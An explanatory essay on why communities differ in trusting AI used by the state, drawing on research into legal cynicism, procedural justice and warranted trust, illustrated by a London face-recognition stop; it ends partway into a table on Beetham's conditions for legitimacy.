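# Why communities differ in trusting AI used by the state, and what earns it legitimacy

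## What trust, legitimacy and legal cynicism mean

State-deployed artificial intelligence (AI) is software that predicts, recognises, scores or decides about people on behalf of a public authority. Police cameras compare faces in a street with a list of wanted people, judges receive scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and benefits offices rank claims by the likelihood of fraud. Communities differ in how far they trust these systems. Researchers look for part of the explanation in people's past experiences with the police and other institutions, so they draw heavily on older work about why people trust and obey the law. In that work, it is easy to confuse what makes people trust an authority with whether the authority deserves their trust.

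### A stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of street violence, walked past a police live face-recognition camera near London Bridge. He had just finished a shift with the group, and officers told him he was a "wanted man", according to *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026). Live face recognition scans passing faces, turns each into a set of measurements, compares these with a police watchlist and raises an alert if the match is close enough.

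Thompson resembled his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson himself, according to the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). The officers who stopped Thompson asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the court's press summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). They let him go after checking the brother's police record and seeing a passport photograph on Thompson's phone. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that backed his legal case, gives a harsher account in *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*. It says officers held him for almost 30 minutes and kept demanding fingerprints after he had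 shown them several identity documents.

Suppose two of Thompson's neighbours hear about this. One points to a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras there and police made 173 arrests, one of which ended in a two-year sentence for a registered sex offender. This neighbour adds that mistakes are rare, because the London system raised one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024. The other neighbour notes that 2.1% of alerts in those same months were false, or about one in 48, which is the figure that matters to somebody an officer has just stopped. This neighbour also shares a fear that Thompson put to the court, that police often place the cameras where many Black people live.

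They could still disagree even if they accepted all the same numbers, largely because they expect different things from the police next time. Those expectations come from earlier stops, from burglaries that the police did or did not solve, or from vicarious experience, which means learning through family, neighbours or the news how an authority has treated other people.

### The systems and the people who act on them

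Face recognition is one of several kinds of software that authorities now use on the public.

| Kind of system | What it outputs | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition | An alert that a passing face resembles one on a watchlist | Officers in the street |
| Face search from a photograph | A likely identity for the person in the picture | The officer who took it, or a detective |
| Number-plate readers | A match with a list of vehicles, and a record of where and when each car passed | Patrol officers, and detectives who search the record later |
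| Crime prediction | A ranking of places, or sometimes people, by expected crime | Commanders who assign patrols |
| Court risk assessment | A score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing | The judge who sets bail or sentence |
| Benefits scoring | A score for the chance that a claim contains error or fraud | A caseworker, or further software that stops the payment |
| Chatbots | A written answer to a question about rules or services | The member of the public who asked |

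The boundaries move. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page describes both watchlist cameras and a tool for officers who decide to photograph someone. The campaign group Privacy International (2026) reported in November that the force had begun a six-month trial of face recognition on 100 officers' phones.

In most of these cases, an official decides how to act on the AI's output. At London Bridge, an officer threatened arrest after the software found a resemblance. Under the force's current policy, adopted seven months after the stop, an alert alone should not count as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers must make their own assessment before they approach anyone. People who report distrust of "police AI" may therefore distrust the software, the officer using it, or both, and survey questions rarely separate the two.

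### Trust and legitimacy

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an authority or system that could harm them. An authority or system is trustworthy if it has the competence, fairness and good purpose to justify that reliance. Either can exist without the other. For example, claimants may distrust a well-run benefits office because of how its predecessor treated people, while people who have never needed to appeal a decision may trust a careless one.

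Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to exercise its power and ought to be obeyed. It overlaps with trust but is not the same. Someone can accept that the police are entitled to run cameras but doubt that the cameras work, while someone else can think the cameras are very accurate but deny that anyone has the right to scan a crowd. Legitimacy is warranted when the belief rests on conduct that justifies it, and the number of people who hold the belief doesn't determine which conduct would justify it.

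Legitimacy in this sense also differs from legality. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) describes how an American presidential task force on policing came to treat legitimacy as a psychological question of public confidence, where earlier discussions had concentrated on whether police acted lawfully. One reason for the change was that the public did not regard the police as more legitimate, even though American police had become more professional and crime had fallen steeply.

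Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued in court that the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition leaves officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026, holding that the policy contains adequate safeguards against arbitrary use. The judges stressed that they were not considering the merits of face recognition as a policing tool, and said they had heard only "thin submissions" on racial discrimination. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that Thompson announced he would appeal. The court found the policy lawful, but its lawfulness was probably not what worried neighbours who distrusted the cameras.

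### Legal cynicism

Legal cynicism is a form of distrust in which people in a community share the view that law and its agents are illegitimate, unresponsive and unable to keep people safe. The sociologists Sampson and Bartusch introduced the term in *Legal Cynicism and (Subcultural?) Tolerance of Deviance*, a 1998 analysis of interviews with 8,782 residents of 343 Chicago neighbourhoods. They adapted it from "anomie", the older sociological word for a condition in which a society's rules no longer bind people.

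The study mainly set out to separate cynicism about the law from approval of crime, and it found that people can want crime stopped yet have little faith in those whose job is to stop it. Among Black and Latino residents, 29% and 31% respectively scored in the top third of the cynicism scale, compared with 19% of white residents. But both groups were also less tolerant than white residents of misconduct by teenagers, including fighting.

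Kirk and Papachristos (2011), in *The Structural and Cultural Dynamics of Neighborhood Violence*, give an account of how the view forms. Residents have bad encounters with police and other legal institutions, often in places that are also very poor. They talk to one another, and separate experiences settle into a common expectation of how the police will behave. On this account a newcomer could pick up the expectation without ever having been stopped. (Legal estrangement, the legal scholar Monica Bell's term, reaches further, to a group's exclusion from the law's protection, with distrust as one result.)

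Studies measure legal cynicism differently, which affects how far one can compare their findings. Sampson and Bartusch asked people whether they agreed with five statements about rules in general, such as "Laws were made to be broken" and the claim that there are no longer right and wrong ways to make money. They measured satisfaction with the police on a separate scale. Kirk and Papachristos, using the same Chicago survey, combined the item about laws being made to be broken with two from the police scale, on whether local police prevent crime and keep order in the streets. Their measure is closer to the definition above, which includes the law's agents. A neighbourhood can also score as cynical on it largely because residents think, perhaps correctly, that the police are doing a poor job.

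### The four parts of procedural justice

Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority uses its power, whatever the outcome for the person concerned. Psychologists usually divide it into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. The idea developed around meetings between people, so each part has to be adapted somewhat before it can apply to a camera or a score.

Voice is the chance to state one's case to an authority that considers it. An officer gives a driver voice by asking for an explanation before deciding whether to write a ticket. A benefits system gives a claimant voice by letting them answer a fraud flag before the payment stops, provided that a caseworker who can remove the flag reads the answer. Tyler and colleagues extend the idea to having a say in the design of policing policies. This form may matter more for cameras, because passers-by cannot state their case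 while the software scans them.

An officer is neutral if they decide on the facts and apply the same grounds for a search in every neighbourhood. The obvious counterpart for a face-recognition system is equal error rates across racial groups. The High Court had unchallenged evidence that a 2023 test of the London system found no statistically significant difference by race. Thompson's complaint about where police put the cameras also concerns neutrality, but no test of error rates can answer it, because police can still use a system that is equally accurate for every racial group far more often on some streets than on others.

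A police officer can show respect by explaining a stop politely and out of earshot of the person's friends. An agency can also show it in an automated debt letter, by explaining in plain words how it calculated the sum and by not calling the recipient a fraud before anybody has checked.

The idea of trustworthy motives is harder to apply to software. An officer can say what she is trying to prevent and act accordingly. Software has no motives, so people have to judge the motives of the authority that bought it. For instance, a police force might publish the purpose of its number-plate readers and refuse to use the records for anything else.

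The College of Policing's *What works*, guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommends much the same things and adds that officers should explain both their decisions and how they reached them. The parts of procedural justice can vary separately. In the College's *Procedural justice in custody*, which compares three custody suites, one suite scored lowest on voice (65%) and another on trustworthy motives (73%), while scores for respect and neutrality hardly differed.

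### Why legitimacy matters

Legitimacy is of practical use to authorities. Tyler and colleagues conclude from psychological research that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance with the law and cooperation with legal authorities at least as strongly as worry about punishment does. They say fear of punishment works to some extent, but its effects are usually small, and keeping the risk of being caught credible requires costly, continuous surveillance. AI cameras may well lower this cost, but there is still evidence that the perceived risk of punishment is only modestly related to whether people offend, and cameras cannot make witnesses come forward.

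The College of Policing advises that police legitimacy depends more on whether people see the police as fair than on whether they see them as effective. It also warns that consent is harder to win from people who feel over-policed or under-protected. The same neighbourhood often experiences both over-policing, meaning too much suspicion and force, and under-policing, meaning too little protection.

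Distrust of the police can affect residents' own safety. *Police violence reduces trust in the police among Black residents* draws on the theory of police legitimacy to explain that people who distrust the police are less likely to see reporting a crime as a workable solution. Kirk and Papachristos argue that if calling the police seems useless, people may settle disputes and protect themselves without them, sometimes violently, even where few approve of violence. In *Legal Cynicism, Collective Efficacy, and the Ecology of Arrest*, Kirk and Matsuda (2011) use legal cynicism to explain why many crimes in poor minority neighbourhoods, where the victims also live, never lead to any sanction.

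An authority that residents see as legitimate gains compliance whether or not it has behaved well. Residents benefit only if their confidence is well placed, so more perceived legitimacy is not always good for them.

### How to read the evidence

A correlation means that two things vary together. Kirk and Papachristos found that Chicago neighbourhoods with more legal cynicism in a 1994–95 survey had higher homicide rates in 1996–98. The cynicism might have contributed to the killings, earlier killings might have made people cynical, or something else, such as neglectful policing, might have produced both. Researchers usually narrow these possibilities by measuring the supposed cause first and adjusting for rival explanations, which means comparing neighbourhoods that are alike in poverty, turnover of residents and so on. Kirk and Papachristos did both, but neither step can rule out a factor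 that nobody measured. Adjustment can also change how a finding is interpreted. Sampson and Bartusch found that concentrated disadvantage in neighbourhoods helps to explain why Black residents were more cynical than white residents.

In a randomised vignette experiment, participants read short descriptions of a situation, and chance decides which version each person reads. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, gave 1,800 Americans descriptions of a judge deciding on bail or a sentence, either by expertise alone or with some degree of help from AI. Because chance assigns the versions, the readers of each should be alike on average, so a difference in their ratings can be attributed to the version they read. Judges who relied on expertise generally got higher ratings for legitimacy. These experiments are limited in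 realism, since reading about a bail hearing is much less frightening than attending one. Researchers also can't assign race at random, so when such a study finds that Black and white participants respond differently, it shows that the difference exists but not what in people's lives explains it.

An interaction effect is a difference between groups in the size of a treatment's effect. Suppose members of group A rate a human decision 6 out of 10 and the same decision by a machine 4, while members of group B rate them 4 and 2. The algorithm penalty is the amount by which people mark a decision down because a machine made it. Here it is 2 points in both groups, so there is no interaction, even though group B is more distrustful and rates both decisions lower. If group B had also rated the machine's decision 4, its penalty would be zero, and the interaction would be (6 − 4) − (4 − 4) = 2 points.

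The distinction matters because a community that distrusts police AI may do so only because it distrusts the police. Fine and colleagues report that Black participants rated AI-assisted decisions as fairer than white and Hispanic participants did. This compares average ratings, so finding out whether the AI itself changed the groups' ratings by different amounts also requires each group's rating of the judge who worked without it.

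## How a history of policing could shape trust in a machine

A community that distrusts the police will not necessarily distrust police software. Whether it does depends partly on where the distrust came from, and researchers have two main accounts of that. Social psychologists start with what people infer about their own place in society from how officers behave, while sociologists start with the neighbourhood and what residents learn from one another. Neither group had software in mind, so deriving predictions about AI from their theories takes some work.

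### Fair treatment as a sign of belonging

In the first laboratory study of procedural justice, in 1974, people in a staged dispute trusted the judge more when the procedure gave them more control over presenting the evidence, as Lind (2017), in *Trust and fairness*, recounts. Self-interest might explain this, since people who control the evidence can hope for better results. Lind and another psychologist, Tom Tyler, developed a different explanation, the group-value model. Its reasoning goes like this:

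1. People get part of their self-worth from belonging to groups, such as a workplace, a city or a nation.
2. They judge their standing in a group by how fairly its important representatives treat them.
3. Neutral, respectful and well-meant treatment therefore tells them that they are full members, and biased or contemptuous treatment tells them that they are not.
4. People who feel like full members grow more attached to the group. They see its authorities as more legitimate and accept their decisions more readily, even unwelcome ones.

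On this view, a driver may think better of the police after being fined by an officer who listened than after being let off with a warning by one who sneered.

Tyler, Degoey and Smith (1996), in *Understanding Why the Justice of Group Procedures Matters*, distinguish two messages in fair procedures: that the person is a respected member of the group, and that the group is worth being proud of. They studied families, workplaces, a university and the US Supreme Court. According to Smith and colleagues (1998), feeling respected partly explained the link between how an authority treated people and how they felt about the larger group.

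The model applies less well when people don't care about the group that the authority represents. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, studied 221 employees of a public body who had been in conflict with a supervisor from a different ethnic background. Among employees who identified strongly with both the organisation and their own ethnic group, fair treatment predicted acceptance of the supervisor's decision about twice as strongly as a favourable outcome did (standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.27). Among those who identified strongly with their ethnic group but weakly with the organisation, fair treatment was a weak predictor (0.11) and a favourable outcome was a strong one (0.71).

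These groups were small, only 29% of the people who received the questionnaire returned it, and a dispute at work is very different from a police stop. Still, if the pattern also holds for policing, courtesy will achieve least with people who feel least part of the society that the police represent, and past policing may be why they feel that way. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that fair treatment could also make people identify more with the group, which would leave some room for recovery.

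Platow, Brewer and Eggins, in *Authorities' knowledge of shared group membership and its effects*, argue that people learn nothing about their standing from a hearing if they think the authority doesn't know they belong to its group. A face-recognition camera doesn't identify the person walking past as a fellow Londoner. If they are right, it could treat that person faultlessly for years without making them feel valued. The officer who follows up an alert could still make that person feel valued, or the opposite.

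### An outlook that residents share

In the legal cynicism account, distrust is a property of neighbourhoods as well as of individuals. The experiences residents can share with each other differ between neighbourhoods, partly because police behave differently from place to place. Kirk and Papachristos review several explanations for this, including that officers may treat everyone they meet in a "bad" neighbourhood as if they shared its reputation. Another is that where crime is high, each officer has more calls to answer, so the police investigate a smaller share of crimes. Residents can therefore meet more suspicion and get less help even if no officer acts out of malice.

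Kirk and Papachristos call the resulting outlook a "frame", a lens through which people interpret what they see. Their example comes from the sociologist Mario Small's study of Villa Victoria, a housing project in Boston. Older residents saw it as a community that activists had fought to save in the 1960s, and they took part in its affairs. Later residents saw it as "the projects" and took part less. A frame matters most when the facts are ambiguous. Passers-by can watch how an officer talks to a teenager, but they can't see what a camera does with their faces, so they rely more on what they already believe about the people running it.

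Kirk and Papachristos expect a "cultural lag", in which cynicism persists for some time after the conditions that produced it have gone. They did not test whether the cynicism itself lasted, but it plausibly could if residents pass the outlook on to newcomers and children.

Sampson and Bartusch put more weight on powerlessness. They cite a 1978 study by Kapsis of a poor Black neighbourhood that a city boundary cut in two. Residents on the side outside the city, where services were inadequate and political connections weaker, were more likely to feel that society's rules had broken down. This suggests that having a say in how the police use AI could matter to people regardless of how well the police then use it.

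How far residents' distrust should spread also depends on what they are cynical about. In *Reconceptualizing the Relationship between Legal Cynicism and Contacting the Police*, Zanger-Tishler, Sampson and colleagues (2025) criticize most research on whether cynical residents call the police for mixing up cynicism about the law in the abstract with opinions about the police. Someone who thinks the local police are useless has no particular reason to distrust software in a benefits office, but someone who thinks that no public rule protects people like them has a reason to distrust both.

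### Legal estrangement and its three sources

In *Police Reform and the Dismantling of Legal Estrangement*, Monica Bell (2017) argues that the term "cynicism" focuses too much on residents' attitudes and too little on what produced them. She instead uses "legal estrangement" for both the attitude and the conditions behind it, including officers' behaviour and the law itself. She draws on interviews with 64 young people in Baltimore a few months after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died in police custody there in 2015. She identifies three sources of estrangement.

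Procedural injustice is unfair treatment that a person experiences directly. At about 11:30 one night, an officer stopped Justin, an 18-year-old about to leave for college, and his friends for walking in the road on their way to a station. They explained that the trains stopped at midnight, and the officer assured them that they would catch theirs, but he didn't let them go until about 12:05, with a warning. Bell has little doubt that the stop was lawful, but Justin concluded that the police do not value his time, and he now expects disrespect whenever they stop him.

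Bell uses "vicarious marginalisation" to mean the effect on people of seeing or hearing about the police mistreating others. Jamila, also 18, said her own encounters with police were mostly good or neutral. When she was ten, officers who came to a fight at her home took her and her sister out for snacks. But she had recently watched an officer beat a friend with a baton after the friend ran from him outside a school. Days before her interview, she saw an officer dancing with children in her courtyard. She liked this but did not expect it to change many minds.

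Structural exclusion is the unequal distribution of good policing through rules that look neutral. For example, rules on pay and seniority tend to send the most experienced officers to the wealthiest areas. Bell also cites Michael Wood, a former Baltimore officer, who said he would leave his post in a prosperous, mostly white neighbourhood to make arrests in a poor, mostly Black one. He needed to meet an expected number of arrests, and arresting a judge's son could have caused him trouble. Lemuel, 24, noticed the other side of this when he tried to burgle a house in a richer area and the police arrived faster than he had ever seen them come to his own neighbourhood. (Bell points out that a different police department covers that area, which might explain some of the difference.)

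### Whether better manners are enough

American police reformers have relied heavily on training officers in procedural justice. Bell calls such measures "ultimately an impoverished response to estrangement", partly because they aim at the wrong outcome. Researchers on legitimacy mostly study whether people will obey and cooperate. By that standard, Shawna, another of the young people in Baltimore, shows no problem, since she obeys the law and approves of her mother's calls to the police. But she avoids the local shopping mall because of the officers there, and she has given up her childhood hope of joining the police.

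Training also leaves in place the laws and staffing rules that produce structural exclusion. A polite officer can still be patrolling the wrong street to meet an arrest quota. Courtesy may even work against people, since American courts sometimes consider an officer's politeness when deciding whether someone agreed to a search voluntarily. Bell shares other scholars' worry that training could teach officers to discriminate and invade privacy more effectively.

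She accepts that procedural justice benefits people who deal with the police and can raise perceived legitimacy across racial groups. Much of her complaint is about policymakers who reduce the theory to politeness, and she grants that most legitimacy researchers would not call procedural justice a complete solution.

The theory's defenders can reply that it covers more than manners. Tyler and colleagues want police to replace a "warrior culture" with a "guardian culture" and to think of themselves as a service, which would change how officers understand their job. Huo and Molina (2006) extend respect from individuals to communities. Their term "subgroup respect" means how far an institution acknowledges, accepts and values each group within the whole. This is close to Bell's concern with whether the law treats a community as part of society. Kirk and Papachristos, who also study neighbourhoods,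 recommend fairer police procedures as a remedy for cynicism.

In *Centering race in procedural justice theory*, Jackson, McKay and colleagues added beliefs about racism in policing to the standard model. They surveyed 1,500 US residents in June 2020, just after a police officer killed George Floyd. Respondents who thought the police treated people respectfully and without bias tended to see them as legitimate. But those who thought Black communities were both over-policed and under-policed tended to question police legitimacy, especially if they identified with the Black Lives Matter movement. Both patterns held among Black and white respondents.

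This defence incorporates much of Bell's argument, because it includes the point that how the police treat a whole community can damage legitimacy in ways the older model missed. A single survey can't show what caused what, and June 2020 was an unusual month. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much the police can achieve by making encounters fairer without changing how policing is distributed. I think Bell is right that fairer encounters are not enough on their own.

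Jamila's own encounters had mostly gone well, and Lemuel was comparing how quickly help arrived. Police officers could likewise explain every face-recognition stop courteously while their force still put the cameras in the same few streets.

### Three predictions about AI

If these theories are roughly right, a community with a bad history of policing could respond to police AI in at least three ways.

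Under inheritance, people treat the software as one more thing the police do, and trust it about as much as they trust the police. This follows most naturally from legal cynicism, since residents' existing outlook would shape how they saw a new camera. People would likewise trust software run by an operator they liked, whether or not the software deserved it.

If people respond with relief, they welcome the software because it takes decisions away from officers they distrust. If they object to whom officers choose to stop and how officers speak to them, a machine that neither chooses whom to stop nor speaks to them might be an improvement. Bell describes a similar proposal without AI, in which police would stop and search people chosen at random so that young Black and Latino men no longer felt targeted. But the relief could be misplaced, because software that learned from Wood's arrests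 would count crimes in the poor neighbourhood and miss those in the rich one.

The reach explanation is that people fear the software because it lets the same institution watch more of them, more often. Bell begins with a dissent by US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who warned that the court's decision treated people as subjects of a carceral state, "just waiting to be cataloged". Jackson and colleagues found that people were more likely to see the police as legitimate if they thought the police respected the limits of their authority. A camera that scans everyone on a street could seem to exceed those limits even if it never made a mistake.

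Suppose a trusting community rates an officer's decision 6 out of 10 and a machine's 4, which is an algorithm penalty of 2 points. Suppose also that a distrustful community rates the officer's decision 4. The distrustful community's rating of the machine would then help distinguish between the predictions.

| Prediction | Distrustful community's rating of the machine | Other findings that would favour it |
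|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | About 2, the same penalty | People rate identical software differently under different agencies, and a scandal about officers lowers trust in it |
| Relief | 4 or more, little or no penalty | Approval is highest where the software replaces officers' discretion, and falls if officers can override it |
| Reach | Below 2, a larger penalty | Limits on where and how police use the software raise approval, while better accuracy does little |

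The ratings alone could mislead, because a community that already rates officers close to zero has little room to rate a machine lower. Its penalty for the machine will look small even if nobody feels any relief. Different predictions could also hold for different systems. Relief is more likely where software replaces an officer's judgement, and reach is more likely where it adds to what officers already do. Live face recognition in London mostly adds to what officers do, because they still decide whom to approach and the cameras scan everyone else as well.

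### A worked illustration

A simple example, which is an illustration and not a published model, shows why a bad history might be slow to overcome. Suppose a community's trust is its estimate of the chance that the next encounter with the police will be fair. A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent uncertainty about such a chance. Its two parameters act here like counts of past fair and unfair encounters, and its mean is the fair count divided by the total. Each new encounter adds one to the matching count.

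A community at Beta(2,8) has a trust of 2/10, or 0.2. Suppose it would accept a new camera once its trust exceeded 0.7. After *n* fair encounters, its trust is (2 + *n*)/(10 + *n*), so it needs 17 fair encounters, which bring its trust to 19/27. If residents also learn of three unfair encounters, the denominator rises by three and the community needs 24 fair ones, for a trust of 26/37. A community at Beta(8,2) starts at 0.8, so it needs no fair encounters. Three unfair encounters would lower its trust to 8/13, or about 0.62, but four fair ones would raise it above 0.7 again.

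The length of the history matters as well as its balance. A community at Beta(20,80) has a trust of 0.2, the same as the one at Beta(2,8), so a survey of average trust would give the same result for both. But the community at Beta(20,80) would need 167 fair encounters to pass 0.7.

Under inheritance, the camera starts with the police's counts. Under relief, it might start afresh, for example at Beta(1,1), where trust is 0.5 and two fair encounters are enough. The model fits reach less well, because residents fear the number of encounters more than the chance that each will be unfair. At a trust of 0.2, residents who expect ten encounters a year expect eight to be unfair. If cameras raise the number to 50, they expect 40 unfair encounters, although their trust hasn't changed.

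The model gives every encounter the same weight, although people tend to remember bad experiences better than good ones. It assumes that everyone agrees on what was fair, but an officer might have recorded Justin's stop as a courteous warning. It treats a community as one person who never forgets. Residents like Shawna, who stay away from the police, would have few new encounters, and a patrol car that never comes does not count as one. The model also counts only what residents learn about, which may differ from what happened. A police force that concealed the three unfair encounters would need seven fewer fair ones to pass 0.7, without having treated anyone better.

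## When trust in a public system is warranted

A police force that conceals its mistakes can win trust sooner than one that admits them, so raising trust is a poor aim on its own. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made this point since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argues that people need to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from everyone else. Institutions can help by being trustworthy and by offering evidence that outsiders can check. An authority that did this might be trusted less for a while, because some of the evidence would be unflattering.

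### Trust that comes from the wrong place

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) examine what makes trust in AI well placed. On their account, a person trusts a system if she believes it will keep to a "contract", meaning whatever she relies on it to do, and accepts that she could be harmed if it doesn't. They insist on stating the contract explicitly because a system can keep one contract and break another. For example, a benefits score might predict overpayments accurately on average but wrongly flag far more immigrants than other claimants.

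A system is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping the contract, and trust in it is warranted if that capability caused the trust. Jacovi and colleagues test this by asking whether making the system better or worse could change how much people trust it. In their example, developers with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better-looking screens. But a user who trusts a model because of its screen would trust it just as much if the model were broken, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model works.

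*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Suppose a claimant trusts a benefits office because its letters look professional, and the office does score claims well. Her trust is appropriate but not warranted, because the letters could look just as professional if the scoring got worse.

Under this definition, researchers could test how much trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, secretly improving or damaging the system, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. It would be unethical to do this with a court's bail scores, and most defendants would not notice the change anyway, since each sees only one decision. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as expert opinion, records of the system in use or results on test cases.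 Jacovi and colleagues say that such an evaluation deserves trust only if a system must be able to keep the contract to pass it.

Whether trust in state-deployed AI is warranted depends on more than the software. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, argue that researchers should study the application, the agency's practices and the surrounding regulation together. For example, a laboratory test of a fraud score can't show whether any caseworker will read a claimant's appeal.

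### Institutions that can show their work

In *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Purves and Davis (2022) argue that to be trustworthy, a police force or court must be competent and must respond to the fact that people depend on it. A trustworthy friend responds by caring, but an institution may not be able to care, so they look at whether its rules, incentives and checks are designed to make officials act as the public counts on them to.

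Purves and Davis give the example of the Rampart scandal in Los Angeles, which implicated as many as 70 police officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. An internal inquiry found that supervision had been inadequate. Purves and Davis argue that the weak supervision would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of it.

They add a third requirement, that the institution give people adequate reason to believe it is competent and responsive. Algorithms make this requirement harder to meet. A Wisconsin judge consulted a program called COMPAS before sentencing Eric Loomis, who had been convicted of eluding the police, to six years in prison. COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, but its method was a trade secret. Loomis appealed, arguing that this denied him an individualised sentence and a reliable process, but the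 state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016.

Purves and Davis describe four kinds of opacity: trade secrecy, most people's lack of training to follow the code, models too complex even for experts, and agencies' concealment of how officials use the output. Sometimes the officials do not understand the system either. A Los Angeles police captain, asked how a crime-prediction program worked, said it involved "a mathematical equation I know nothing about".

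Purves and Davis think opacity is harmful even when the algorithm is fair and more accurate than a human. Arrest records can carry old discrimination into software that isn't given anyone's race. If outsiders can't inspect the data and the method, the police can't show Black residents, who have reason to suspect discrimination, that this isn't happening. Comparing results across racial groups isn't enough, because results don't show everything about how the software produced them. For example, the software might count a defendant's lack of schooling against him when the state had given him a bad school.

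The weak step is from "cannot show that it is trustworthy" to "is less trustworthy". A stranger without references may still be honest, so it seems clearer to say that opacity deprives the public of grounds for trust. But opacity sometimes makes the institution worse too. Purves and Davis mention a New York prisoner who lost a parole decision because of an error in the data behind his score. Trade secrecy kept him from proving that the error had affected the score, which removed a chance to correct the system. Their remedies include regular outside audits and clear procedures for dealing with errors, which would improve an agency and give people evidence about it.

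### How fair treatment can pacify people

Courtesy and a hearing are also some evidence that an authority deserves trust, but the authority can stage them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a settlement conference where the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse because she wanted to tell a judge her side. The judge put on a robe and had her testify in an otherwise empty courtroom, and she then accepted the settlement.

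MacCoun's worry is that authorities can use the appearance of fair procedure as a cheap way to distract people from unfair outcomes. Some critics call the result "false consciousness", the Marxist term for workers' ignorance of how a system really treats them. His most direct evidence is a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which an experimenter set students' workload:

- One group had no chance to comment.
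- Another heard a demanding tentative plan and gave their opinions, after which the experimenter announced a plan closer to what they wanted.
- A third heard that the decision was final but that the experimenter would welcome their views. He listened, then calmly repeated the decision.

Students in the third group rated the procedure as less fair than the second group did, but fairer than the group with no say did. They also felt more in control than the group with no say, although the experimenter had told them plainly that they had no influence. A real authority could invite people to speak without telling them that they had no influence.

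Defenders of procedural justice reply that a hearing has value of its own. When New Jersey introduced arbitration for car accident claims, the people involved rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning, and it would be odd to say they were deceived about wanting that. Defenders also argue that the people with most reason to feel excluded are not always easy to win over. MacCoun notes that fair treatment did little to reconcile employees to a supervisor's decision if they identified strongly with their ethnic group but weakly with the larger group they shared with the supervisor.

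Another reply is that people rely on procedure mainly when they know little else. In laboratory studies that MacCoun reviews, having a voice made less difference when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy or what other people had received. In another study, participants who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence considered a conviction unfair even if the trial had been fair. This is reassuring only where people can get such information. A claimant who receives a courteous letter about her stopped payment usually doesn't know how many similar claimants were wrongly flagged. If the agency doesn't disclose those figures, she has little to judge it by except the letter's courtesy.

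Tom Tyler has said his research is neutral about whether people ought to be satisfied with the legal system. That is reasonable for a researcher, but it doesn't help a police chief decide whether to use the findings. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* questions the usual practical argument for treating people fairly, that it makes them cooperate and comply, because the causal links are often too weak and unreliable to support policy. If officials owe people respect anyway, they have a reason to show it whether or not people obey in return.

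Authorities can use algorithms to make their decisions look justified. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to legitimate punitive decisions. A defendant who hears that a neutral score supports his detention may not know that the judge ignores other scores. Powerlessness may make him more likely to trust the court anyway. Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, point to earlier work suggesting that people who face procedures they can't understand may compensate for their insecurity with groundless trust in the authorities.

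### When distrust is the right response

Distrust can also be warranted. Parviainen and colleagues cite the political scientist Russell Hardin's view that distrust is the proper attitude towards a government that performs poorly. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy goes further in *(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015), arguing that distrust can be good for democracy.

Krishnamurthy bases her account of distrust on Martin Luther King's writings about the civil rights movement. She defines distrust as a confident belief that some person, group or institution will not act justly. King came to distrust white moderates who said they shared his goals but kept advising patience. Trusting them would have given him a reason to wait. His distrust led him instead to marches and other non-violent direct action, which put pressure on people who would otherwise have left segregation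 in place. Distrust of this kind can therefore act as a check on tyranny.

Her argument shows that distrust can be useful, but not that it is accurate. Residents who wrongly suspect a face-recognition system of being unfair might sue and get a clearer policy as a result. Others might be right to distrust a fraud score but achieve nothing by it.

Distrust can also bring about the failure people expect. Purves and Davis describe a loop in which people who distrust the police stop coming forward as witnesses, the police solve fewer crimes, and their incompetence gives people another reason for distrust. The effect of distrust depends on how people act on it. Demanding an audit puts pressure on the agency and may produce better evidence, while staying away from the police does neither and may leave a victim without help. But people who have asked many times and got nothing can't be blamed much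 for staying away.

### Rules, shared beliefs and consent

Trustworthiness alone does not make power legitimate. A competent, well-meaning stranger still has no right to search someone's bag. The political theorist David Beetham proposed three conditions that power must meet to be legitimate. *Beyond Procedural Justice* (Bottoms and Tankebe, 2012) applies them to police and prisons. Beetham thought the same conditions apply in all societies, although the specific rules and beliefs involved differ. The face-recognition examples below are illustrations.

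| Condition | Beetham's name for its failure | Example with face recognition |
|---|---|---|
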